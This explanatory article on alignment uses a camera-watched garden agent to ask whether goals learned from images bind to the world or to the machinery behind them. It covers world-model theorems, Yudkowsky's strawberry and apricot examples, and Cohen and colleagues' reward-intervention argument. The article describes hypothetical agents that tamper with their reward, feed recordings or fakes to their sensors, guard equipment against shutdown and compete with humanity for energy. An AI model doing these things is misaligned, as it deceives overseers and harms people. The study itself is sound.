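# Value binding for agents trained on images: why an agent may care only about what produces its observations

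## Agents trained on images and the argument about their goals

Value binding is how a goal that an agent learned in one set of concepts comes to refer to particular things in the agent's current model of the world. It is a topic in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. If an agent learns from images, its goal may bind only to the images, or to the equipment that produces them, even after the agent works out that the images come from a physical world.

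Suppose an agent tends a garden that it sees only through a camera. A computer processes the video and sends it to a screen, and the agent receives what the screen shows, one picture at a time. These pictures are the only observations it has ever received. It can open a water valve, move a shade or switch on a lamp. After each action, a small program gives the agent a score based on the picture, high if the leaves look green and upright and low if they look brown or limp. Training adjusts the agent to raise its scores, and after long enough the garden does very well. The designers have only seen the agent keep the picture green while the camera, computer and screen were working, but they would probably describe it as an agent that wants healthy plants.

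### A hidden state and a stream of pictures

An agent, in this literature, is any system that chooses actions in light of what it has received so far, and the score is its reward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard formal version, the partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which the agent never sees. The agent gets an observation $o_t$ (here, the picture) and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves on:

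$$o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is drawn at random from". The agent's choice can depend on its history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything it has received and done so far. The agent's policy is the rule that turns histories into actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

The state $s_t$ includes more than the garden. The next picture depends on the water in the soil, but also on dust on the lens, the software on the computer, the screen's backlight and the mains voltage, and all of these are part of the state. Here, "image chain" means the causal path from the scene through the camera, computer and screen to the agent's input. Every link in this chain is also part of $s_t$.

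Zhu writes the reward as $r(s_t, a_t)$, a function of the true state, and takes it as given, noting in a footnote that designing a reward is a separate engineering problem. The scoring program in the garden has access only to the picture, not to $s_t$, so it computes $r(o_t)$. It therefore rewards something in the observation, although the designers care about something in the state.

A world model is an agent's internal account of what causes its observations and how its actions change them. Zhu complains, fairly, that people use the term for very different things, from video generators to learned simulators, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Some world models predict the next picture directly. Others first compress the picture into a short list of numbers and predict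 how those numbers will change. A latent variable is something the model infers but never observes, such as soil moisture. A world model's ontology is the kinds of things it treats as existing. One garden agent might have plants in its ontology, while another might have only green patches that grow and shrink.

### Why predicting pictures leads to causes

Nobody has to tell the agent about soil. The pressure to represent it comes from prediction. Given the setup above, the chance of each possible next picture is

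$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s,\,s'} p(o_{t+1} \mid s')\; p(s' \mid s, a_t)\; P(s \mid h_t)$$

From right to left, the terms describe how a learner guesses the current state from the history, works out how the action changes that state, and predicts the picture the new state gives. The history affects the prediction only through the guess about the state, so a learner that keeps this guess up to date can throw away every old picture and predict just as well. Tracking the state also saves effort. One number for soil moisture accounts for the droop of the leaves, the colour of the earth and how fast the plant will recover after watering. Without that number, a learner would have to store each regularity separately.

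The algebra shows that the hidden state is enough for perfect prediction, but not that it is necessary. Suppose the roots in the garden could be white or yellow, and their colour never affects the pictures, whatever the agent does. A learner that doesn't distinguish these two states predicts just as well as one that does. Training for prediction therefore favours learning the causes of images only as far as those causes affect the images.

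Video models give some idea of how far that is in practice. Meta trained a system called V-JEPA by hiding parts of video frames and having the network predict a compressed description of the hidden parts, with no physics built in. According to Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, its prediction error rose sharply when a ball rolled behind an obstacle and did not come out, and it scored nearly 98% on IntPhys, a test of whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. A well-known model that predicts raw pixels did little better than chance. V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, also did little better than chance on a harder version of the test that Meta built for it, partly because it could take in only a few seconds of video. Such a system can keep track of a ball behind an obstacle, but it could not have linked a plant's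 wilting to someone forgetting to water it three days earlier.

### Competent agents and their world models

There is a stronger argument for the agent's having a world model, and it starts from what the agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct the workings of its environment from its choices alone. The agent in the theorem accepts goals built from simple parts, such as "reach this state eventually" or "take this action and have that state come next", strung together in sequence. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth $n$. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any policy could have. From such an agent one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of the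 probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent pairs of bets. In the garden example, the agent will water a wilted plant ten times, but first it must open one of two valves. If it opens the left valve, it succeeds if the plant revives at most $k$ times. If it opens the right valve, it succeeds if the plant revives more than $k$ times. A perfect agent chooses the bet it is more likely to win. If watering revives a wilted plant seven times in ten, the agent switches from right to left when $k$ is raised to 7, so an observer who has never seen the garden can infer a probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table of probabilities. For an event with probability 0.5, the observer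 can estimate the probability to within 0.1 from a perfect agent of depth 51. An agent that succeeds half as often as it could needs depth 101 for the same precision.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the rate the formula gives. A second theorem shows, however, that the choices of an agent that cares only about the very next moment give no information about the transition probabilities.

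The garden violates some of the theorem's fairly demanding assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible if plants can die. The bound is also weak for rare events, since an error that is small in absolute terms can be much larger than a tiny probability. A very capable gardener's world model could therefore omit a screen that fails once in several years. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

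The most important assumption here is that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random, but requires a stricter limit on failure ($\delta$ below one half). The goals in the paper are still about true states, even though the agent sees only observations, so an agent can succeed without ever knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are about observations instead, the guarantee can vanish. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on how the world works, so nobody can recover the world's workings from it. How much an agent with observation goals must know in less extreme cases, including that of the garden agent with its picture-based score, is an open question.

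### Good prediction without the right law

The best-known negative result concerns planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To test whether it had also found Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet, reasoning that a model that already had forces in its world model would learn this quickly. Its force predictions were poor. When they fitted formulas to these predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and did not depend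 on distance. For a comparison model with access to the true state, they got the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues' results with the board game Othello are more relevant here. A network trained on lists of moves learned to produce legal moves. When asked, after some further training, to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the legal moves on that board were frequently the same as on the real one. They describe this as recovering enough of the board to work out what comes next. As in the example of the white and yellow roots, the network had merged states that its training did not require it to tell apart.

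Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit result depended largely on how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs so that the model would learn to recover from its own errors, and varied the number of past positions it received. With a window of 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of an ellipse almost perfectly, matching Kepler's description of an orbit. With a window of two, it encoded gravitational force almost perfectly, matching Newton's. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's current and previous positions are enough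 to determine the next one over short enough intervals. The same kind of data therefore produced two different ontologies, depending on the length of the window, and the network that encoded ellipses made better long-range predictions.

These findings do not contradict the theorem. The orbit model only made predictions and did not have to achieve a long series of goals. Richens and colleagues also start from a fixed list of states and recover the probabilities of moving between them, whereas Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network divides the world into those states at all. It seems safe to assume that the garden agent has some sort of world model, particularly if it is good at long tasks. Whether that model represents plants roughly as a gardener thinks of them depends on details of the agent's design and training that its scores would not reveal.

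### Systems that learn or act from pixels

The garden agent is an idealisation, but parts of it exist in real systems. The closest is Dreamer 4, an agent built to play the video game Minecraft from raw pixels (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game purely from recordings, a task of more than 20,000 actions. Its training has three stages. First, a world model learns from recorded video to compress frames and to predict how they change in response to mouse and keyboard input. Then it learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards in the recordings. In the last stage, the policy practises inside the world model's predictions, with the predicted reward as its score, and never interacts with Minecraft itself. The policy therefore improves against an estimate of reward, which the network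 computes from compressed frames that it generated itself.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent of the same name, which acts in many 3D games. The agent receives 720p video frames and no information about the game's internal state, and it responds with key presses and mouse movements, as a human player would. It can also train itself in a game it has not seen before, with one Gemini model setting the tasks and another scoring the attempts. Unlike the garden agent, SIMA 2 starts from a language model trained on much of the internet, so it doesn't have to discover that screens and computers exist.

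Some of SIMA 2's tests took place in worlds from Genie 3, a network that generates an explorable scene on request. An ordinary game has a program that keeps track of where a tree is, but in a generated world there is no tree apart from the computation that draws it. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the successor in *Genie 4* in October 2026, with real-time simulation, sound and more advanced physics. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before, and the company names training environments for robots and agents among its uses, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. An agent could soon learn gardening in a world like that, where the only physical things behind its images would be machines.

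Many capable agents work without images. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents had finished the game from a fresh start in just over 27 hours. The agents controlled their characters by writing 2,783 programs that used a software library for Minecraft bots. An argument about screens doesn't apply directly to these agents, though some mechanism also produces the data they receive.

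### The argument in five steps

The worry about the garden agent goes as follows.

1. **The agent infers a world behind its images.** To predict and control the pictures, it builds a world model with latent variables for things it never sees, such as water in the soil.
2. **Training does not settle which part of that world its goal is about.** Healthy plants and healthy-looking pictures earned the same reward. The agent may have ended up with a sensory goal, which the right observations satisfy, or an environmental goal, which only the right state of the outside world satisfies, to use a distinction that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws.
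3. **On learning how its images are made, its goal may bind to the machinery.** The agent discovers that the "garden" it has been tending reaches it by way of a camera, a computer and a screen. If its goal used terms that its improved world model no longer contains (an ontological crisis), the goal has to attach to something else, and the equipment that makes and displays green pictures is one candidate. The result would be a substrate goal, a goal about the machinery that produces and sustains the observations.
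4. **It then has reason to sustain, build and guard that machinery.** Screens break and power supplies fail. An agent that wants working screens showing green leaves will want spares, a second generator, and some way to stop people from switching things off.
5. **The rest of the world matters to it only as means or threat.** The real tomatoes are useful for as long as pointing a camera at them is the easiest way to get green pictures. The gardener is useful while she repairs the cable and dangerous when she reaches for the plug.

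Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what may happen, and steps 4 and 5 are claims about what follows if it does. Someone can therefore accept all five and still think the outcome unlikely. Most disagreement about how likely it is will be about steps 2 and 3.

Guarding the equipment would not by itself show that an agent cares only about the display, because an agent that cared about the plants would also look after the camera to see what it was doing. For that agent, the camera's upkeep is an instrumental goal, something it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. The two agents would behave differently if an easier source of green pictures became available, such as a recording of last summer. The agent that cares about the display could play the recording on a loop and let the garden die, while the other would have no use for it.

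Part of steps 4 and 5 has support that doesn't depend on screens. The online answer *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* argues that an AI with no interest in the physical world would still find uses for matter and energy, such as more hardware, cooling for its processors, or probes that collect further resources. It compares this to mining by humans, who have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground but dug enormous pits because they wanted things made of metal. This argument would apply equally to an agent that cared only about pictures and to one that cared about the screens themselves, so it gives no reason to think that a goal would move from the pictures to the screens, which step 3 needs.

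## Why the training data may not settle what the goal is about

Good scores don't reveal whether the garden agent is after healthy plants or green pictures, and those are not the only candidates. Its image chain runs

$$\text{scene} \to \text{camera} \to \text{computer} \to \text{screen} \to \text{input}$$

and a goal could be about any link in it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each training episode (one complete run, from planting to harvest) ends with a single score of 1 or 0. Here is one goal for each of three links:

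- The garden goal is an environmental goal. An episode meets it ($G = 1$) if the plants are healthy.
- The machinery goal is a substrate goal. An episode meets it ($M = 1$) if a working screen displays healthy-looking leaves.
- The picture goal is a sensory goal. An episode meets it ($O = 1$) if the picture at the agent's input shows healthy-looking leaves, however it got there.

The scoring program looks only at the picture, so the score is $R = O$. Call the chain faithful if the screen displays what is in front of the camera and the input carries what is on the screen. In a faithful episode, $G = M = O$, and therefore $R = O = M = G$. Three equally skilled agents, each with a different one of these goals, would earn the same scores. They come apart only when the chain breaks:

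| What happens | Garden goal | Machinery goal | Picture goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain faithful, plants healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain faithful, plants wilted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plants die while the computer is frozen on an old green frame | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plants die while someone bypasses the screen and feeds a recording into the input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Ten thousand episodes and one more

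Suppose someone has the full record of training and wants to work out what the score depends on. Before looking, they think the garden is the likeliest answer, then the machinery, then the picture, with odds of 6 : 3 : 1. (The numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule tells them to multiply these odds by the probability that each hypothesis gave to what actually happened. In a faithful episode all three hypotheses predict the same score, so the ratio between any two of these probabilities is 1. After 10,000 faithful episodes it is

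$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{garden})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{picture})} = 1^{10\,000} = 1$$

and the odds are still 6 : 3 : 1. A million more episodes like these would not move them. The same record could meanwhile teach a learner a great deal about watering, because hypotheses about watering disagree about what the next picture will be.

Then, in episode 10,001, the computer freezes with a lush frame on the screen, the heating fails and frost kills the plants. The score is 1. Suppose each hypothesis allows a 1% chance that the score is wrong for some random reason. The garden hypothesis predicted a 0, so it gave this score a probability of 0.01, while the other two gave it 0.99. The new odds are

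$$6 \times 0.01 \;:\; 3 \times 0.99 \;:\; 1 \times 0.99 \;=\; 0.06 : 2.97 : 0.99$$

The probability of the garden hypothesis has dropped from 60% to about 1.5% in one night. But the odds of the machinery hypothesis against the picture hypothesis are still 3 to 1, because the screen and the input agreed. Telling these two apart would take an episode like the one in the last row of the table.

The reader of the record also has to know that the plants died. An agent that saw only a green picture would take this for another episode in which the picture was accurate, unless the picture suddenly changed from lush plants to blackened ones when the computer restarted.

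The designers might try to use the accident to teach the agent the right goal. If a gardener finds the dead plants and changes the score to 0, the odds become 5.94 : 0.03 : 0.01, and the garden hypothesis has more than 99% of the probability. It has that much only because the list leaves out other hypotheses that fit the corrected score equally well. The goal may be about what the gardener believes about the plants, or about the number that arrives at the end, whoever produced it. The hypothesis about the number would have fitted the uncorrected score too.

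*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the reward function as a physically implemented program that turns information about the state into a number, and points out that an agent seeking reward may have an incentive to change the program's code or its output. For the garden agent, the program and its output add at least two more links to the chain after the picture.

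### Strawberries, apricots and the people who label them

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the same difficulty in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* with an imagined AI whose task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person, User1, puts objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there, which labels the scene as a positive example. The designers want the labels to refer to strawberries, but the labels come from the end of a long causal chain that includes a farm, User1's choice, User2's eyesight and her finger.

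Several concepts would sort the training examples correctly, including "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make User2 think of strawberries" and "anything that ends with the button going down". Once the AI can make its own objects, these concepts would lead to different actions. It could make a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs to the button and presses it. If it then checked whether it had produced a positive example, it would conclude in either case that it had.

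More labelled pictures do not help, and may make things worse. Correct labels do not change the odds, just as faithful episodes do not in the garden. Incorrect labels favour concepts further down the chain. In Yudkowsky's example, User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A sufficiently detailed account of what makes the button go down explains that label, while no fact about strawberries does.

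A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose User2 makes 10 slips in 10,000 labels, and the AI understands the control room well enough to predict each of them. The best the strawberry hypothesis can do is to allow for random errors at a rate of one in a thousand, which gives the whole set of labels a probability of

$$0.999^{9990} \times 0.001^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-35}$$

The button hypothesis gives the data a probability close to 1. Many theories of learning penalise complexity by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra binary digit needed to write it down. Even if the button hypothesis needed 100 more digits than the strawberry hypothesis, it would still be much more probable given the data.

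This depends on the AI being able to predict the slips. An AI that knows nothing about banana peels has to treat the slips as noise under either hypothesis, so the simpler concept has the advantage. Yudkowsky therefore expects the problem to appear late, because an AI might have a good concept of strawberries during development and only later come to understand User2's psychology. He also thinks machine learning might be able to get around the problem, for instance by limiting how complicated the strawberry concept can become. His claim that the button concept always wins is about a very capable learner that optimizes only for predictive accuracy.

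The webcam also allows a simpler failure. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, an article from a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, contrasts the concept "this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry" with "a cause of these pixels is a strawberry". An AI with the pixel concept could finish its task by holding a photograph of a strawberry up to the webcam. The article poses the open problem of finding an algorithm that learns the causal concept and keeps pursuing it even when it could fool its own senses.

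Arbital's companion article *Environmental goals* describes an AI whose task is to put an apricot on a plate, and a human observer who presses a reward button on seeing one. The article lists four ways the AI could get the reward without supplying an apricot. It could fool the observer with easily made fakes, take control of the button, change how the button affects what it senses, or take over the reward channel. Each method interferes at a step closer to the agent than the one before, so a safeguard at one step, such as a more perceptive observer, does not protect the steps after it.

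The article also proposes a test. During training, designers restrict the agent's actions so that it can get reward only by producing apricots. They later lift the restriction, giving the agent easier ways to get reward. The article predicts that an agent trained by standard methods would switch to these, although nobody had run the test when the article was written. The test also requires that the agent be able to interfere with all of its sensors. If one camera were beyond its reach, an agent that cared only about that camera's readings would pass, and its designers would wrongly conclude that it cared about apricots.

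### Item 19 and a reply to it

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 19, he argues that nobody knows how to use loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), sense data or rewards to make anything inside an AI system point at particular things in its environment. To the extent that current methods come with any theory, he thinks, they align a system only with fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward.

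He then argues that no such function is safe for a powerful agent to maximise. Nobody knows a rule about webcam images that guarantees the world is safe whenever the images satisfy it. This part of the argument is hard to dispute. It generalises the last two rows of the garden table, where the picture is perfect but the plants are dead, and it would hold however the agent worked internally.

The claim about what training can do is more open to argument. Yudkowsky allows that goals may end up being about the environment by accident, and says this happened at least partly with humans. In item 21 he gives a reason not to expect such accidents to produce the goals designers want. Training can correct wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a goal that matches the reward on every training case and goes wrong elsewhere produces no error for training to correct.

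A published reply to item 19 starts from AI researcher Alex Turner's idea that a trained agent need not end up pursuing reward. In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts of Hear This Idea explains this with dogs. A dog given treats can come to want more treats. But if a breeder repeatedly picks the best performer from a litter of ten and breeds from it, none of the dogs ever learns that there was a competition. On this view, reward is a tool that changes how the agent computes, as a chisel changes a block of wood. The lack of a function of webcam images that is safe to maximise then matters only if the agent is going to maximise such a function. Nobody knows how to make a trained network care about its sense data, just as nobody knows how to make it care about strawberries.

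The reply rebuts the assumption that training on pictures must produce a goal about pictures. The table of goals doesn't support that assumption either, since the goal about the garden also gets full marks. But the reply doesn't supply the method that Yudkowsky says is missing. If nobody can choose whether a goal is about the sense data or the world, the designers of the garden agent still can't tell which goal they have produced.

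### The box that displays a number

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that this ambiguity could lead to catastrophe. They consider an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and they write that no observation can refute this conclusion.

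The main example begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, truthfully reporting how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the box is right by definition, the designers can't have measured the wrong thing. As Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea, it would be odd to call the goal misspecified in this case, yet the reward still has to reach the agent through physical equipment.

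Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The far hypothesis (Cohen calls it "distal") is that the reward equals the number on the box. The near, or "proximal", hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. A curious agent can find out which is right by putting paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the far hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera records.

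The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the far hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
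5. With a rich enough range of actions, it is probably possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The garden example shows how assumptions 2 and 4 work together. Suppose the agent's best efforts still produce a brown picture in one episode out of twenty, and it assigns a 40% probability to the machinery and picture hypotheses together. If either is true, playing a recording on the screen would recover the lost points. Over the next 10,000 episodes, the expected gain is $0.4 \times 0.05 \times 10\,000 = 200$ points, while trying the recording once would lose about one point. With only five episodes left, the expected gain would be a tenth of a point, too little to justify the test. Cohen agrees that an agent with a short enough horizon should not behave as the paper describes.

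The first four assumptions imply that the agent wants control of its reward, and the last two make this disastrous. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent would never stop trying to raise the chance that its camera records a 1 forever. More energy can always slightly reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. People would therefore be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, they would have none left to live on.

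One obvious fix is to run the paper test during training and tell the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that the designers have to tell it somehow, perhaps by pressing a button. The near hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data perfectly. This version is a little more complicated, and Cohen thinks it's worth investigating whether enough such exceptions could make an agent ignore the near hypothesis. The gardener's corrected score has the same weakness.

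### Which assumptions critics reject

Turner argues against assumption 1, or against what Cohen takes it to include. A very capable agent will surely form good hypotheses about its surroundings, but that doesn't mean it will try to maximise whatever it learns about the origin of its reward. Critics give the example of a monk who works out that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because of what it would do to the things the monk cares about.

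Cohen replied to Hear This Idea with a different example. An agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to find out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. It must therefore treat something it observes as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with anything it observes. Cohen also doubts that a system could gain reward far better than any human without trying to.

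The example is convincing for agents that must discover their task as they go, but less so for the garden agent, which has had one task throughout. Cohen says that a narrow system might do its job well without any such reasoning, and gives chess as a case where assumption 3 fails. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that decides who has won. If a critic says that the program just wants to win at chess, Cohen takes this as another way of saying that it is enormously biased towards the far hypothesis.

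Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large that bias will be in agents that act in the physical world. Cohen expects it to be small, because an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers can add the near hypothesis with almost no extra modeling. Cohen seems right that the agent could easily think of the hypothesis, but Turner's side disputes that the agent would then act on it.

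The interviewers also questioned assumptions 5 and 6, noting that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that other advanced AI systems might stand in the way. Cohen expects those systems to accept an offer that secures their own rewards too. He also thinks an agent that falls short of taking over would avoid doing anything visibly bad, because people would switch it off if it did. Someone who rejects only these two assumptions can still accept that the agent would prefer controlling the camera to improving the world.

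### An uncertain agent and an agent with one goal

The odds of 6 : 3 : 1 were those of an unspecified reader of the training record. If that reader is the agent, then the agent is uncertain about its own goal. It receives the score as an observation, keeps several hypotheses about what the score depends on, and can change its mind after a night when the screen is frozen. Cohen and colleagues discuss agents like this.

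But the garden agent receives only pictures. Its training program uses the scores to adjust it, and may leave it with one fixed goal that happens to fit them. Such an agent needn't have any view about where the scores come from. The odds then describe the designers' uncertainty about which goal the agent has, and the prior odds represent how readily training produces each goal.

Suppose these agents have all been looking after the plants and learn that a recording would earn full marks. The uncertain agent has a reason to try the recording, but an agent with a settled garden goal doesn't. An agent with a settled picture goal could start playing the recording without testing it first, because it only ever cared about the picture. Only further training would change either settled goal, and the direction of the change would depend on which of the agent's computations the new scores strengthened.

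When several goals fit the training data, an agent may pursue the wrong one in a new setting. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and trained agents have done it in experiments. One of the interviewers describes a video game in which the player must reach a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. An agent trained on this game may keep running to the right after the star has moved. Cohen considers this a failure of open-mindedness, because a more competent agent would try one goal, look at the reward and adjust. He expects agents that can't do this to be of limited use in some settings, but grants that in some of the experiments the agent no longer receives any reward, so it has nothing to adjust to. A garden agent would also have no reward to adjust to if its designers switched off the scoring program after training.

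Confusing the two claims leads to two kinds of mistake. Cohen and colleagues' argument does not show that an agent with a settled garden goal would abandon it when it learned about the camera. And preventing the paper-and-camera experiment, for instance by ending the rewards when training ends, would not be enough, because an agent that already had a picture goal would keep it.

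## What pulls a goal towards the outside world or towards the image

When several goals would earn the same scores in training, something other than the scores must determine which one the agent ends up with. The likely candidates are features of the learner: which goals it can express briefly, which variables its world model keeps, what it learned from text beforehand, and which of its computations the rewards happen to strengthen.

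### The shortest goal

Under the same penalty for complexity as in the strawberry example, a goal that takes $L$ binary digits to write down has

$$P(\text{goal}) \propto 2^{-L}$$

A goal's length is measured in the terms of the agent's own world model. Suppose that early in training the garden agent's model contains only coloured patches. To use invented numbers, "most of the picture is green" might take 30 digits, while "the plants are healthy" might take 300, because the agent would first have to build the idea of a plant out of patches. The goal about green would then be favoured by a factor of $2^{270}$.

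Later the model has 1,024 latent variables, and one of them tracks the health of the plants, because that helps to predict pictures. Picking out that variable takes 10 binary digits, and "keep it high" might take another 5. The garden goal now takes 15 digits, half as many as the goal about green, so it leads by about 33,000 to 1. A picture goal can use the same concept and become "the picture shows a healthy plant", but it needs extra digits for "the picture shows". If that takes 4 digits, the garden goal leads by 16 to 1.

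A concept the agent already has can therefore reverse the preference, so it matters when the agent learns it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) suggests that training changes a network most easily by building on what it has already learned. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general. An agent that learns to act before it has any concept of a plant may end up with a goal about green patches and keep it. Dreamer 4's world model learns from recorded video before the policy starts to practise, so a garden agent built that way would have a chance to form the concept of a plant first.

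The garden goal can easily lose its lead, though. Say that once in 10,000 episodes the screen freezes on a green frame while the plants die. If the garden goal has to treat this as random error, like User2's slips, it gives the whole record a probability of

$$0.9999^{9999} \times 0.0001 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-5}$$

That is as bad as adding nearly 15 digits. One accident cancels almost the entire lead over the goal about green and puts "the picture shows a healthy plant" ahead by about 1,700 to 1. A world model that has a variable for the plants may also have one for the screen, and specifying the screen variable takes the same 10 digits.

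A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure these lengths in a trained network. Training adjusts millions of numbers in small steps, without comparing the binary lengths of different goals. It may well be biased towards simple goals, but what counts as simple will depend on the network. The models of planetary orbits encoded either ellipses or forces, depending on how many past positions they received, and a garden agent's concept of a plant could depend on an equally incidental detail.

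### One plant in many pictures

A tomato plant looks different from each side, at noon and at dusk, wet and dry. Each image gives the agent information about the same plant, but the exact pattern of pixels never repeats, so it is useful for a world model to keep track of the plant. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make this idea precise in *Natural Latents*.

Take two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, say the view of the garden from the north and the view from the south. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once you know $\Lambda$, one view tells you nothing more about the other:

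$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either view alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, or very nearly:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing the view, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

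Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to work out when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, exactly when hers is natural. She needs redundancy because Bob could use the north view itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since the south view adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of the north view alone. Bob could equally have used the south view, so her variable must also be a function of that view alone. Redundancy is also sufficient, because anything that can be determined from each view separately is information the views share, and Bob's variable must carry all of that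 information.

Here Alice stands for the designers and Bob for the garden agent. If the designers' concept of plant health is natural over the two views, the agent's world model must contain it in some form, however strange its other concepts are. Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that minds converge on concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already largely worked out what things it might refer to.

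The conditions are hard to meet, and for some sets of observations no natural latent exists. Plant health alone would probably fail mediation, since the two views also share the weather and the time of day. The guarantee also assumes that both agents divide their observations in the same way. A reader of a companion essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, objected that choosing which properties to compare already relies on the abstraction one is trying to explain. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter wrote that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. In the garden, early root rot would be an example.

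A worse problem for the garden agent is that information about the machinery is redundant too. Both views reach the agent through the same computer and screen, so it can tell from either one whether the screen is working or has a yellow tint, probably more reliably than it can tell whether a tomato is healthy. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bike, which one can read off any small patch of a picture of it. But the same patch also gives the colour of the bike's image, and nothing in the picture distinguishes the two.

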